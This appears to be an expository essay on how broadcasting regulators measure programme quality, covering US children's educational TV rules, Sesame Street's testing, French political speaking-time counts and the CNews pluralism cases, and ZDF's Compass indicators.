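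In 2008 the communication researchers Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos did a similar study for the advocacy group Children Now. They rated 120 episodes of 40 series, including 90 from commercial stations. TVWeek listed their five criteria: how clear the lesson was, how often the programme repeated it, how engaging it was, how closely it related to real life, and whether characters were rewarded for learning it. The researchers called episodes with 11 or 12 points "highly educational", those with 7 to 10 "moderately educational" and those with 6 or fewer "minimally educational", according to Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar*.

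| Rating | Commercial episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highly educational | 12 | 13% |
| Moderately educational | 57 | 63% |
| Minimally educational | 21 | 23% |

The share rated highly educational had fallen by more than half in a decade, according to Youth Today, which implies that it was once above 26%. Different people did the coding ten years apart, so stricter scoring could explain part of the fall, though it would have to be much stricter to explain all of it.

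The study also found that 59% of stations showed only the minimum three hours. UPI (2008) reported that just 3% showed more than four, and that more than a quarter of the programmes contained high levels of physical or social aggression. The broadcasters' association had told the FCC in 1996 that stations averaged over four hours a week, though under the older, looser definition. The three-hour rule probably raised the output of the stations that had shown the least, but it gave the others no reason to do more.

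Broadcasters defended the programmes as educational. In Next TV's *NAB Defends Kids Shows*, a Children Now representative replied that it was not acceptable for 23% of them to have low value. Children Now also conceded that the study had left out the new digital channels, where the broadcaster Ion was showing many more hours of children's programmes.

A high score means an episode presents a lesson well by the coders' criteria, but they did not test whether children learned it. The eight series the study named as exemplary included *Sesame Street* and *The Suite Life of Zack and Cody*, a Disney sitcom about twins who live in a hotel, according to CBS News' *8 Top Educational Kids' TV Shows Listed*. Amy Jordan, who oversaw Annenberg's research on children's media policy, said that most of the commercial networks' programmes taught social lessons. "We actually don't know the take-away value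 of those kinds of programming," she said in On Wisconsin's *What Is Educational Television?*.

### The Univision settlement

In one prominent case, the FCC challenged what stations had counted as educational programming. From 2004 to 2006, 24 stations belonging to the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision counted *Cómplices al rescate*, a telenovela about 11-year-old twins who discover each other and swap identities. The United Church of Christ objected when Univision's Cleveland station applied to renew its licence.

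In 2007 Univision agreed to pay $24 million, then the largest sum the FCC had ever obtained from a single company. Univision needed the FCC to approve its sale to private investors, so it had good reason to settle quickly.

The payment showed other stations that a bad claim could be expensive. However, the FCC never had to defend its view of the programme in court, so the settlement is a poor guide to what counts as educational. A telenovela was also an easy case. It would be much harder to prove bad faith over a mild sitcom with a moral, which might well have been rated moderately educational in the 2008 study.

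### The loosening of 2019

According to figures in the FCC's *Children's Television Programming Rules* (2019), children aged 2 to 16 watched 115 minutes of broadcast television a day in 2000 and 37 in 2017, while their online viewing rose from 2 minutes to 123. Fortune (2019) reported that CBS, Fox and NBC lobbied for looser rules.

According to the broadcasters' association, 95% of the audience for the educational programmes on stations that carried NBC and CBS was over 18, and about two thirds was over 55. On average, fewer than 90 children per station watched a given programme through an aerial. That figure excludes cable viewers, but it suggests that many stations were airing three hours a week of children's programmes that hardly any children watched. This is close to what Goodhart's law predicts, though the move to online video would have reduced the audience for good programmes too.

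The FCC decided to give stations more freedom rather than conclude that they needed to make more attractive programmes. It kept a minimum requirement because some poorer families still relied on free broadcast television.

The FCC's evidence for allowing educational programmes at 6am was weaker than it looked. In 1996 it had found that under 5% of children were watching at that hour on a typical weekday. In 2019 it cited data showing that 20.7% of children used a television between 6am and 7am at least once in an average week. The second figure covers a whole week, so it isn't directly comparable with the first. If each of those children had done so on only one day, about 3% would have been watching on an average day.

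The FCC also stopped requiring stations to state each programme's educational aim in writing. The requirement was supposed to make stations think about what they were teaching, but they usually bought the programmes in packages, and many only had to pass on the statements the sellers supplied.

Stations can now put up to 52 hours a year of their regular educational programmes on a secondary channel, which cable companies need not carry. A station that uses the annual target has to schedule 104 hours of weekly programmes, so it can show as little as an average of one hour a week of these on its main channel. It can show that hour at 6am. The other 52 hours of the target can be specials or short items at irregular times, as long as they are on the main channel.

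The FCC cited Qubo, Ion's free children's channel, as evidence that children had alternatives. Qubo carried 111 hours of educational programmes a week, and Ion had promised to "remain dedicated to serving the needs of children" whatever the FCC decided. Qubo closed in early 2021, after the broadcaster Scripps bought Ion. Public television's free children's channel was still available, but the FCC had relied on a commercial service that no one was required to keep open.

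Broadcasters also wanted stations to be able to simply certify that they had complied, but the FCC refused because campaigners had used the detailed reports to challenge the licences of stations in Washington and Cleveland. In late 2025, stations could still choose between three hours a week and 156 hours a year, and they had to report annually, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Broadcast Station Filings Due in January 2026* (2025).

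### How Sesame Street set and tested its goals

*Sesame Street* began on American public television in November 1969, two decades before the Children's Television Act. Its producers started by deciding what children should learn. In 1968 the Harvard psychologist Gerald Lesser led seminars at which teachers, psychologists, writers and film-makers agreed on goals for preschool children. Some goals were specific enough to test, such as recognising letters, counting and sorting objects by shape. Researchers worked alongside the writers throughout production.

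Before the launch, the researchers showed material to young children while a slide projector beside the television displayed a new picture every few seconds. An observer recorded when each child looked away from the television. In summer 1969, the researchers found that children lost interest in the street scenes, which had only human actors. Psychologists had advised the producers to keep puppets out of these scenes so that children wouldn't confuse fantasy with reality. After the tests, the producers added Big Bird and Oscar the Grouch to the scenes anyway. Under a rule that required expert advice but no testing with children, the programme might have been duller.

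Children can pay attention to a programme without learning from it, so the Educational Testing Service, an independent testing organisation, assessed children before and after the first season. Those who watched the most improved the most. But the researchers had encouraged only some families to watch so that the others could serve as a comparison group, and many children in the other families watched too. Frequent viewers might also have improved more because their parents taught them more at home.

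For the second season the researchers worked in places where the programme was hard to receive and gave some families access to it. Children in those families again learned more than the rest. In *"Sesame Street" Revisited* (1975), Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that part of the benefit came from the researchers' visits and encouragement. Children who watched at home without these seemed to gain less. They also warned that the programme could widen the gap between richer and poorer children if richer children watched it more.

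In *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared places where the signal carrying *Sesame Street* was strong with places where it was weak. The differences in signal were mostly technical, so the comparison avoided the problem that families who choose to watch may differ from those who don't. Children who lived where reception was good and were young enough to see the programme before starting school were less likely to fall behind the normal grade for their age. The evidence of benefits to their eventual education and earnings was much less clear.

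There is therefore good evidence that *Sesame Street* taught children useful things, although the size of the effect is uncertain. This evidence is far stronger than anything in a station's report to the FCC, but it took years to collect. The FCC could not have waited for a study like Kearney and Levine's before deciding whether to renew a licence.

### Could the FCC have enforced quality?

The most direct method would have been for the FCC to rate programmes and count only those above a certain score. The 2008 criteria look fairly neutral, since coders can judge whether a lesson is clear without agreeing with it, but a clear lesson can still be trivial or false. If the FCC also judged whether lessons were worth teaching, it would be deciding what children ought to believe, with a station's licence at stake. In 1996 it argued that the three-hour rule was constitutional partly because stations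 could choose any topic and express any viewpoint.

A current dispute suggests how contentious such judgements might be. In April 2026 the FCC began reviewing the television industry's age ratings. TheWrap's *FCC Launches Review Into TV Parental Guidelines* reported that it was concerned the ratings didn't tell parents which children's programmes had transgender or non-binary content. *House Dems 'Strongly Oppose' FCC Attempts to 'Censor' Transgender Content* (Winslow, 2026) reported that 68 members of Congress argued in June that the FCC had no authority to prescribe guidelines for ratings. *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content* (Hearn, 2026) reported that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, accused his opponents in September of wanting to keep parents "in the dark". Age ratings are separate from the educational rule, but an official score for educational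 value would lead to the same kind of dispute.

The FCC could instead have regulated how producers made the programmes. It might have required them to state a goal, have an independent researcher test episodes on children, and publish the results. FCC staff would then have checked that the test took place and left the choice of lesson to the producer. Testing could have been affordable, because hundreds of stations often show the same series and could have shared the cost. If testing a series cost $100,000 and 200 stations split it equally, each would pay $500.

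Producers could still game this by choosing goals that almost every child already meets, such as knowing that sharing is nice. Also testing children who had not seen the episode would expose this, since both groups would do equally well. But if the FCC then required a minimum difference between the groups, producers would have reason to teach narrow, easily tested facts and avoid subjects like kindness or curiosity. Publishing the results without a pass mark would reduce that pressure, though it would help only if parents read them.

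Congress also tried paying for better programmes. The 1990 Act created a national endowment for children's educational television and authorised $2 million for its first year and $4 million for its second. An advisory council with expertise in fields such as education and child development was to help choose the projects. The council would have to judge content too, but a producer it turned down would lose only a grant and could still make the programme with other funding.

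## How France counts political speaking time

French stations must time every politician they put on air. Arcom, France's broadcasting regulator, compares the totals with each party's political weight. Rose (2026), in *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules*, described this kind of counting as almost unique in Europe. The timing requirement gives French stations less freedom over political balance than American stations had over children's educational programmes, since American stations could largely decide for themselves which programmes were educational.

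### The rule outside elections

A 2017 decision by the regulator, then called the CSA, reserves a third of a station's political speaking time for the president, ministers and their staff. *Broadcaster must take broadcast times and conditions into account* (Blocman, 2023) explains that parties share the other two thirds fairly, "in accordance with their representativeness". To assess representativeness, the regulator looks at election results, seats, opinion polls and how active a party is in national debate, but it has no formula for combining them.

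An older rule, known as the "three thirds", gave equal time to the government, its majority in parliament and the opposition. This rule suited a country with two political blocs, but it gave little guidance on how to divide time among several opposition parties.

Counting speaking time requires some judgement about content, because the president's words count only when they belong to national political debate. For example, a defence of pension reform will count, but a tribute at a war memorial may not.

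Broadcasters measure the speaking time themselves. Every month they send Arcom a list of the politicians they have had on air and how long each one spoke, and every quarter Arcom compares the totals with the parties' weight, according to the record of a 2025 inquiry hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Arcom publishes the totals, so parties can check their figures.

### Dividing 100 hours

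Suppose a station broadcasts 100 hours of political speech in a quarter. The executive gets 33.3 hours, which leaves 66.7 for four invented parties. Blue is in government, and Green has grown quickly since the last election.

| Party | Share of seats, votes and polls | Hours by seats | Hours by votes | Hours by polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 40%, 30%, 25% | 26.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Red | 30%, 25%, 20% | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
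| Green | 20%, 30%, 40% | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Yellow | 10%, 15%, 15% | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Green would get twice as much time based on polls as it would based on seats. If Arcom weighted the three measures equally, Green would get 20 hours, but the rule doesn't require equal weights. The station therefore can't tell within several hours how much time to give Green's politicians, even if it times them to the second.

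Blue also benefits from the executive's third, because its ministers speak in that time. Blue and its ministers together get 60 hours if the weights are based on seats, and 50 if they are based on polls.

All three measures have drawbacks. Seats depend on the electoral system, which may favour large parties or those with concentrated support. Votes go out of date between elections. Polls are current, but they may partly reflect the airtime a party has already had, so a party given more time because it polls well may then poll even better.

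### Stricter rules in campaigns

During campaigns, stations also count the time they give to candidates and their supporters. On 9 June 2024, President Macron called a parliamentary election, and Arcom told stations in *Elections législatives 2024* (2024) to start counting at 6am on 11 June. The standard was equity, which means time in proportion to a candidate's support and activity in the campaign.

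Presidential elections also start under the equity rule. Later, stations must also give candidates comparable slots. During the official campaign, roughly the last two weeks before the first round, they must give every candidate equal time. There were 12 candidates in 2022, so a channel that gave one of them an hour had to give the others 11 hours in total. Stations keep separate counts for four parts of the day. Broadcasters told the inquiry at the Assemblée nationale that such rules were too strict and could discourage them from covering some subjects, such as local elections. American broadcasters made a similar argument against the fairness doctrine.

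The count also doesn't measure how a station treats the candidates. In June 2024 Arcom gave the radio station Europe 1 a formal notice, an order to comply in future, over one-sided and critical coverage of the election. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the notice, as Blocman (2025) reported in *Confirmation of Arcom's formal notice to Europe 1*. In July 2026 Arcom gave the news channel CNews a notice over a report and a debate it considered too favourable to Rachida Dati, a candidate for mayor of Paris, according to RTL's *Aucune intention de fermer CNews* (2026). Arcom had to review these programmes to find the fault, since a flattering report about a candidate may contain little of the candidate's own speech.

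### Politicians after midnight

CNews belongs to a group controlled by the conservative billionaire Vincent Bolloré. Between 1 October and 15 November 2021, 82% of the executive's speaking time on CNews aired between midnight and 6am, as did 53% of the time for La France insoumise (LFI), a left-wing party. In the daytime, the executive got 8.6% of political speaking time and LFI got 3.7%.

If the executive had received exactly a third of the total speaking time, about 30% of all political speech on CNews would have aired at night, nearly all of it from the executive and LFI. An editor seems to have little reason to arrange such a schedule except to fill a quota.

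The regulator ordered CNews to comply. CNews objected that the rule did not mention the time of day. In January 2023 the Conseil d'État agreed that no text mentioned it, but still ruled against the channel. It reasoned that the rule was meant to help viewers form opinions, and speeches broadcast to very small audiences couldn't do that.

Public radio had the same problem in early 2026. *Respect du pluralisme sur les antennes de l'audiovisuel public*, a written question by Ballard, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, cites Arcom's figures for his own party. Nearly 60% of the party's speaking time on France Inter, and 70% on the news station franceinfo, aired between midnight and 6am. In the daytime, the party had about 9% of political speaking time on each station.

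Radio France, which runs both stations, blamed a "technical error" after a change of software in January, according to franceinfo's *L'Arcom met en demeure Radio France pour "sous-représentation" du RN en journée* (2026). It told The European Conservative that its counting tool did not separate day from night, but the resulting article, *French State Radio Gives RN a Voice*, accused it of bad faith. Ballard writes that Arcom had already alerted Radio France about the second and fourth quarters of 2025. If those alerts concerned the same imbalance, software introduced in January 2026 can't have caused it. The speaking times alone can't show whether anyone intended the result, since a station with a poor counting tool may notice late in the quarter that a party is behind and fill the gap with repeats.

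The dispute over CNews's night-time broadcasts revived in November 2025, when Reporters sans frontières (RSF), a press freedom group, accused the channel of using the night to make up the speaking-time totals of parties it neglected when most people were watching. RSF had counted speaking time itself, and a documentary on the public channel France 2 used its figures. CNews denied the accusation.

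Arcom had already reviewed the first quarter of 2025 and found no significant breach of the speaking-time rules at CNews. After a later complaint about the documentary, it concluded in *The programme ‘Complément d’enquête’, shown on 27 November 2025* (2026) that France 2 should have told viewers that RSF's figures were in dispute. These findings don't show how balanced CNews was at peak times. Arcom checks the hours from 6am to midnight as a whole, so a channel could comply by interviewing one party at 2pm and another at 8pm.

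One remedy would be to weight speaking time by audience. Suppose two parties each get 20 hours on a channel with 300,000 viewers by day and 20,000 at night. If one party gets all its hours by day and the other gets six by day and 14 at night, the second gets about a third as many viewer-hours. But with weighting, a channel could meet most of its duty to a party with one interview before a very popular programme, and viewers would hear little else from that party.

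Stations can also fill speaking time with material of little value. Deputies who proposed a bill in the Assemblée nationale complained that the talk show *Quotidien* runs a segment called "speaking time", made up of interview clips that are often months old. They argued that these clips are worth less to viewers than a live interview with challenging questions, although both count the same.

### Commentators outside the count

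The speaking-time rule applies to politicians, but much of the talk on French news channels comes from hosts, columnists and guests who are not. In September 2021 the regulator told stations to start counting the airtime of Éric Zemmour, a CNews commentator who was expected to run for president but had not yet declared. The views he expressed on his daily programme had hardly changed, but they now counted as political speaking time, and he soon left the programme.

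The gap let a channel satisfy the count and still favour one side. According to testimony to an earlier Assemblée nationale inquiry, Roch-Olivier Maistre, then Arcom's president, thought CNews strictly respected political pluralism but was becoming more like an opinion channel.

RSF asked Arcom to give CNews a formal notice, and Arcom refused. On 13 February 2024 the Conseil d'État ruled that Arcom had to take account of the views of everyone who takes part in programmes, including columnists, hosts and guests. The court gave Arcom six months to re-examine the case (Conseil d'État, *Pluralism and independence*, 2024), but did not decide whether CNews had broken the law.

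That July, Arcom's *Délibération n° 2024-15 du 17 juillet 2024* (2024) set out the new approach. Arcom would look for a "manifest and lasting imbalance" in the views expressed, considering the variety of subjects and speakers and the range of views on each subject. It would normally examine at least a month of output from a news channel and three months from other stations.

A week later Arcom warned CNews over programmes from May 2021. It found that the subjects and speakers were varied, but that the channel's coverage of the courts, the effects of immigration and violence against the police was one-sided.

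### How Arcom judged March 2025

In January 2026 RSF complained about programmes CNews broadcast in March 2025. Arcom's response, its *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026), shows how it applies the new test. Arcom's staff watched 168 hours of the channel's most popular programmes. These made up 23% of the month's airtime but drew more than half of the channel's total audience, according to Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026).

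The staff divided each programme into segments by topic and labelled them using a standard news classification. "Politics and institutions" came up 263 times and "crime and justice" 243 times, and together they made up about half of all topics. Arcom also grouped the segments into narrower themes, such as security, the war in Ukraine and relations with Algeria. It then checked whether speakers in a segment disagreed, whether the same opinions recurred across segments, and whether other programmes in the sample made up for any imbalance.

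On each of the five main themes, speakers broadly agreed in more than three quarters of segments. Even on panels with several members, dissenting views were usually isolated, and hosts sometimes cut them short or dismissed them. Speakers also tended to interpret different subjects in the same way, focusing on immigration and Islam as threats to French society. In the segments on Ukraine, for example, they often argued that France had more urgent problems at home.

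Arcom found the imbalance manifest because one current of opinion dominated the main subjects, and lasting because it continued throughout the month. It set no threshold for either term. CNews could keep its editorial line and its many debates, and Arcom did not require balance in each programme.

CNews had therefore passed the speaking-time test for the first quarter of 2025 but failed the wider test for March. This is possible because a channel can give every party its share of interviews and fill the hours between them with commentators who agree with one another.

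The decision names programmes and dates, so critics can check many of its examples. But it reports no test of whether two coders would agree on what counts as broad convergence, although the Cardiff researchers ran a similar test on their coding of the BBC. It also gives no figures for other channels. CNews would look less exceptional if panels on rival channels agreed in 60% of segments than if they agreed in 20%. Arcom has since decided to monitor all four national news channels for this wider kind of pluralism, which could provide that comparison.

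One month is also a short period for judging whether an imbalance is lasting. Caraty, Sauvignon and Tallent (2026) give some evidence of a longer pattern in *Invisibiliser, polariser, désinformer*, which reports that nobody on CNews spoke against the Duplomb law, a disputed farming bill, throughout July 2025. Caraty and Sauvignon are not neutral observers, because they work for QuotaClimat, which campaigns for more coverage of the environment, but a single critical speaker would disprove their finding.

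Some critics objected to the whole approach. Szczepanski (2026), in *Pluralism of Opinions*, argued that Arcom was moving from fairly objective totals to evaluating ideas. In a written question at the Assemblée nationale, a deputy was concerned that judging whole programmes lets the regulator control editorial lines indirectly, and asked for a published method. These are reasonable worries about a body that can punish broadcasters, especially when it has to decide which views are missing. But under the old rule, a broadcaster could escape the duty by replacing politicians with columnists.

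A formal notice carries no penalty, but Arcom can begin sanctions proceedings if the breach is repeated. CNews said it would challenge the decision. On 26 November 2026, RSF asked Arcom to suspend the channel for a month, and CNews accused RSF of hounding it, according to Satellifacts' *RSF : saisine de l'Arcom pour suspendre CNews pendant un mois* (2026). RSF based its request on 61 hours of programmes from September and proposed interrupting three of the channel's programmes as a minimum. Lecaussin called the request censorship in *CNews : quand Reporters sans frontières se fait l'avocat de la censure* (2026). A suspension would also take the channel's politicians and dissenting guests off air, so it would not widen the range of views broadcast that month.

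### Counting by software

Watching 168 hours of broadcasts is slow, and four news channels together air nearly 3,000 hours a month. Software can already do some of the counting. QuotaClimat and its partners, for example, use automatic transcripts to measure how much airtime 18 channels give to the environment. In March 2026 it received 2.6% of news programming, half the 2025 average.

Software can also distinguish men's voices from women's. In *An Open-Source Speaker Gender Detection Framework for Monitoring Gender Equality* (2018), David Doukhan and colleagues tested one such program on French broadcasts. They reported an error below 0.6% in its estimate of women's share of an hour's speaking time.

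Timing politicians is harder because the software must recognise hundreds of individuals, including new candidates it has few recordings of, and handle interruptions. Small errors also matter more for small parties. If the software assigned 2% of 100 hours to the wrong party, those two hours could equal 40% of the time of a party entitled to five. It would be sensible for software to propose names and times and for staff to check the results for small parties and noisy debates.

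Recognising opinions is harder still. In 2026, CNews defended itself with an automated tally of more than 550 distinct "ideas/opinions" in its March 2025 coverage of the war in Ukraine. Arcom replied that the channel had not substantiated the figure or shown different views in proportions that could restore balance. Such a tally could reach 550 even if every speaker opposed aid to Ukraine, as long as they gave different reasons or examples.

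### Whether to classify commentators

If commentators dominate the airwaves, the obvious way to extend the count is to give each one a political label and time them too. Several associations asked Arcom for something close to this, according to Blocman's *Clarification of how ARCOM assesses pluralistic expression of schools of thought* (2025). They wanted 14 television and radio services, most of them not usually accused of leaning right, to change their presenters, columnists and guests so that each school of thought got time in proportion to its importance.

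The Conseil d'État rejected the associations' case in July 2025. It ruled that Arcom must assess the diversity of views as a whole, without classifying participants by opinion. The associations had also relied on records of politicians' speaking time, although their complaint was about people who weren't politicians.

The case for labels is that they would make the wider test more predictable. A channel could check its balance during the month, as it already can with politicians' speaking time, instead of learning more than a year later that its panelists had agreed with each other too often. Critics could also reproduce the result if Arcom published the labels.

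However, the labels would cause disputes. The Institut Thomas More (2024), a conservative think tank, classified 630 people who appeared on public television and radio. It counted 24% as socialist and progressive and 4% as liberal and conservative, a ratio of six to one. The other 72% were in neither group, so the overall picture depends heavily on how the researchers treated speakers without a clear label. In a later study, the Institut Thomas More (2026) scored programmes and columns instead, and judged that 57% leaned clearly left and 16% clearly right. Other researchers might classify them differently, for instance because they disagree about whether a report on pollution is left-wing.

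Political labels also fit many people badly. A columnist may want both less immigration and higher taxes on the rich. An economist invited to explain inflation may not want to reveal how they vote, and European data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive information. A host who needed ten more minutes of left-wing speech before the end of the month might choose guests for their label and expect them to argue that side.

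Arcom now judges what people say in each segment instead of labelling the people themselves. This suits the columnist with mixed views, whose remarks can be counted on different sides for different subjects, but it takes much more work, and Arcom still has to decide which remarks express the same current of opinion. A compromise would be to count only commentators who have made their allegiance public, such as by standing for office or endorsing a candidate. Zemmour's case was close to this. A channel could still avoid the count by choosing commentators who share a party's views but have never endorsed it.

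The question of labels also came up at the Assemblée nationale's 2025–2026 inquiry into the neutrality, operation and funding of public broadcasting. In a published hearing, a witness said that the 1986 broadcasting law contains two separate duties, one concerning the range of opinions in programmes and the other concerning politicians' access to the airwaves. For a long time the regulator had dealt almost entirely with the second. Neither duty requires each presenter to be neutral, so a public station could in principle employ a left-wing columnist as long as its programmes as a whole included other views.

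The inquiry's chairman, Jérémie Patrier-Leitus, asked Arcom how it had interpreted the 2024 ruling and said one could question whether its penalties had been set at the right level, according to the record of another hearing at the Assemblée nationale. When RSF gave evidence there, its chairman, Pierre Haski, said he had joined public broadcasting the year after he took up that post. He is a foreign affairs columnist on France Inter, where his speaking time doesn't count towards any party's total.

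## How German broadcasters measure their remit

The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among Germany's 16 states, requires public broadcasters to present the widest possible range of subjects and opinions in a balanced way. Broadcasters don't have to time the politicians they put on air. For a long time the states let the broadcasters and their supervisory councils judge whether programming met the treaty's requirement, but recently the states have asked for measurements too. ZDF, the national television broadcaster, responded with the Compass, a set of indicators based mainly on what viewers do and say.

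### A constitutional duty and lay councils

The German constitution guarantees freedom of broadcasting. The Federal Constitutional Court has long held that this obliges the states to secure a range of opinion on air and forbids them to control programmes. *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz* (Jäckel, 2026) traces the system to the years after the Second World War, when its founders wanted to prevent any regime from using broadcasting to manipulate the public again. Frequencies were also scarce, which the American Supreme Court later accepted in *Red Lion* as a reason to regulate broadcasters.

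The states therefore needed someone other than a ministry to check the broadcasters. They gave the job to councils whose members represent social groups such as churches and trade unions. ARD is an association of nine regional broadcasters, each with its own council. ZDF and the national radio broadcaster Deutschlandradio have one each. In 2014 the Constitutional Court limited politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies.

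Council members are lay people who meet several times a year. Among other duties, they rule on formal complaints about programmes. Fries (2026), in *„Weitgehend unbrauchbar“*, reports that the public broadcasters received about 5,000 such complaints in 2025 and that the councils almost always sided with the broadcaster. A complaint that a single report was one-sided usually fails, because a broadcaster only has to achieve balance across its whole output.

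The complaint figures also don't reliably show what went wrong. In February 2026 ZDF's evening news programme *heute journal* showed AI-generated images of deportations in the United States as if they were real. ZDF's director general and its council both admitted the mistake. But the council recorded the complaints as "settled" rather than upheld, because ZDF had already corrected the programme, so the mistake won't appear in the count of justified complaints. When many people complain about the same programme, the council also picks one or two lead complaints and counts only those. If 300 people objected to one programme and one person to another, the statistics could show two complaints.

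Some critics think the people who pay for the broadcasters should elect the councils. The Bavarian administrative court VG Ansbach rejected this argument in *Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht für Wohnungsinhaber* (2026), holding that direct elections would conflict with the duties to secure diversity and keep the state at a distance. Elections might well give the seats to the political parties, which have the most experience in winning them. However, viewers currently have no direct way to remove a council they think is too lenient.

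### Checks on new services and existing ones

Since 2009 the broadcasters have also had a remit for online services. Before launching a new service or changing one significantly, a broadcaster must put it through a three-step test. According to bidt's *Public service online offerings and “internet-specific design tools”*, a blog post from a Bavarian research institute, the broadcaster writes a plan that answers three questions:

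1. How far does the service meet the democratic, social and cultural needs of society?
2. How far does it add to the quality of journalistic competition?
3. How much will it cost?

The broadcaster's own council then decides, whereas the original British public value test divided the assessment between two bodies. Since 2019 the plan has also had to describe design tools such as personalisation, so the procedure now covers ARD's and ZDF's recommenders.

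The test can stop a bad proposal, but it can't show whether an approved service turned out well, and existing programmes don't go through it. Riemann, in *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?* (2025), argues that broadcasters often fill this gap with commercial audience figures because they already have them.

The states addressed the gap by amending the Interstate Media Treaty to require the broadcasters to report every two years on "the quantity and quality of their existing services". The broadcasters also had to set standards for the content and form of their programmes, and standard procedures for checking them. Letting the broadcasters write their own standards protects them from political interference, but it creates the same difficulty as the commitments that the BBC writes for itself.

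### The four levels of the ZDF Compass

ZDF announced the Compass in 2022. In June 2023 it published a declaration with five goals, such as helping people understand the world and representing different ways of life, and the Compass is supposed to show whether ZDF is reaching them. It has four levels:

| Level | Sample indicators | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Total viewing time, number of people reached, market share | Audience measurement, platform data |
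| Quality | Trust, diversity, relevance to society, accessibility | Surveys, plus counts of awards, partnerships and people on screen |
| Impact | Whether ZDF informs, educates, advises, entertains and conveys culture | Surveys of agreement with statements |
| Acceptance | Personal value, value to society, willingness to pay ZDF's share of the fee | Surveys |

ZDF treats usage as a precondition for its other goals, because a programme can't inform people who don't watch it. Its managers chose viewing time and reach as the central measures. Viewing time, unlike reach, is an engagement objective like those commercial platforms pursue.

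The quality level has the widest mix of evidence. To measure relevance to society, ZDF looks at how much other media discuss its programmes, how often it works with civil society groups and which awards it wins. To measure diversity, it combines surveys with counts of the people on screen and behind the scenes, and uses AI to help record the balance of men and women. Experts told Riemann that these counts pay too little attention to how programmes portray people. For example, a crime series could have equal numbers of men and women but cast nearly all the women as victims.

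The impact level corresponds most closely to the verbs in the remit. ZDF scores "educate" by how far people agree with statements about learning, understanding connections, empathising with other people's perspectives and feeling encouraged to think further about a subject. Unlike the studies of *Sesame Street*, these indicators don't test what people know. A viewer could come away from a documentary with a confident but mistaken idea of inflation and honestly agree with all of the statements. A better documentary might score lower if it made viewers realise how little they understood.

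The categories also overlap. Empathy appears under both education and advice, and a sense of community appears under both culture and entertainment. A moving family drama could therefore raise all four scores without teaching viewers any facts, which makes the separate scores less useful for deciding whether ZDF neglects education.

ZDF's managers thought that relying on viewers would help the public accept ZDF and would stop the broadcaster from constantly comparing itself with ARD. An adviser to ZDF's supervisory bodies told Riemann that many people at public broadcasters used to assume that anything they made was "already quality". Surveys can also catch faults that professionals overlook, such as the economic stories that people in the BBC's audience research couldn't follow.

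But viewers can't easily notice what is missing, and some experts Riemann interviewed doubted that individuals can accurately judge certain aspects of quality or a programme's effects on society.

### Advance targets and missing weights

Riemann interviewed seven people between February and April 2024, mostly ZDF managers, along with an outside expert on media quality and a representative of the youth service Funk. He also analysed nine public and internal documents. He found that ZDF built the Compass mainly because of new legal requirements, although managers also wanted to rely less on television market share.

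It helps that editorial units agree on targets with management in advance. Otherwise, as a senior manager told Riemann, a unit can "cherry pick" whichever number has just improved. If a unit has ten indicators, each equally likely to rise or fall independently of the others, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will rise, so a unit that chooses afterwards can nearly always report success. Agreeing on one indicator beforehand cuts the chance of reporting success to 50%. A unit can still negotiate a target it expects to reach anyway.

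The Compass's four levels have no set weights, so if a news programme gains 10% in viewing time but loses three points in trust, managers have to decide for themselves whether it has improved. Not combining the levels into one score is defensible, but some are measured more often than others. An editor may see audience figures every morning and survey results only a few times a year, so usage can come to dominate daily decisions without anyone intending it.

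Riemann found signs of this in the Format-Compass, a version for individual programmes, which ZDF was testing in a few units. Each programme had to declare whether its main purpose was to inform, educate, entertain, advise or convey culture, and to choose usage measures suited to its target audience. ZDF left out the quality level to keep the pilot simple and because it lacked data. Political programmes had the most to lose from the omission, because much of their value lies in qualities such as trust and relevance to society. A manager predicted that conversations would still start with "Our show didn't perform today". Another interviewee said that ZDF would have to consider whether it still needed some of the programmes that did badly.

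The interviews took place before ZDF had finished the tool, and Riemann did not interview the journalists who would have to work with it. His study is good evidence of how managers designed the Compass and what they worried about, but it can't show whether the Compass changed ZDF's programmes. Sascha Hölig, a media researcher who advised ZDF's council for two years, later said in Leibniz-HBI's *Sascha Hölig on His Work on ZDF’s Self-Regulation Declaration* that the number of figures sometimes made it hard to keep track of what each one could show about ZDF's goals.

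### Content analysis and the Mainz study

ARD relies more than ZDF on content analysis and on journalistic standards that coders can check, but at least one ARD member, MDR, also surveys people in its region. Since 1985, ARD and ZDF have jointly commissioned comparisons of the programmes on public and private channels.

Independent researchers have used content analysis to test the common accusation that public broadcasters lean to one side. *Fehlt da was?* (Maurer, Kruschinski and Jost, 2024) examined nine widely used public news formats from April to June 2023. These included the main evening news on ARD and ZDF and the accompanying websites, four regional television bulletins and Deutschlandfunk's evening radio news. The study compared them with privately owned news media on which subjects they covered, which people and organisations appeared, how they evaluated politicians and parties,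 and where they stood on broad social conflicts.

According to a press release from Johannes Gutenberg-Universität Mainz (2024), economic policy was prominent in the coverage, and the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens dominated it. On average, the public formats were "not necessarily" more diverse or more balanced than the private media.

Some newspapers took the study as proof of a left-wing slant. The amount of coverage each party received is weak evidence for this, because the SPD and the Greens were in government at the time, and reporters quote governments heavily, as the Cardiff researchers found at the BBC. A dispute over Green economy minister Robert Habeck's law on replacing gas and oil boilers also took up much of that spring's political news, so three other months might have produced a different ranking of subjects and parties. The evaluations of parties and the positions on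 social conflicts are better measures of slant, because a party can get a lot of coverage that is mostly hostile.

Public broadcasters are funded by a compulsory fee partly because they are supposed to provide a diversity that the market alone would not. If their news is only about as diverse as the average private outlet's, this argument for the fee looks weaker.

But the study covered only news, and a range of opinion could appear in documentaries, discussion programmes or late-night radio instead. According to the administrative court in Ansbach, Maurer and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of programmes and period limited their conclusions. The court had to consider the study because a man who refused to pay the fee cited it as evidence.

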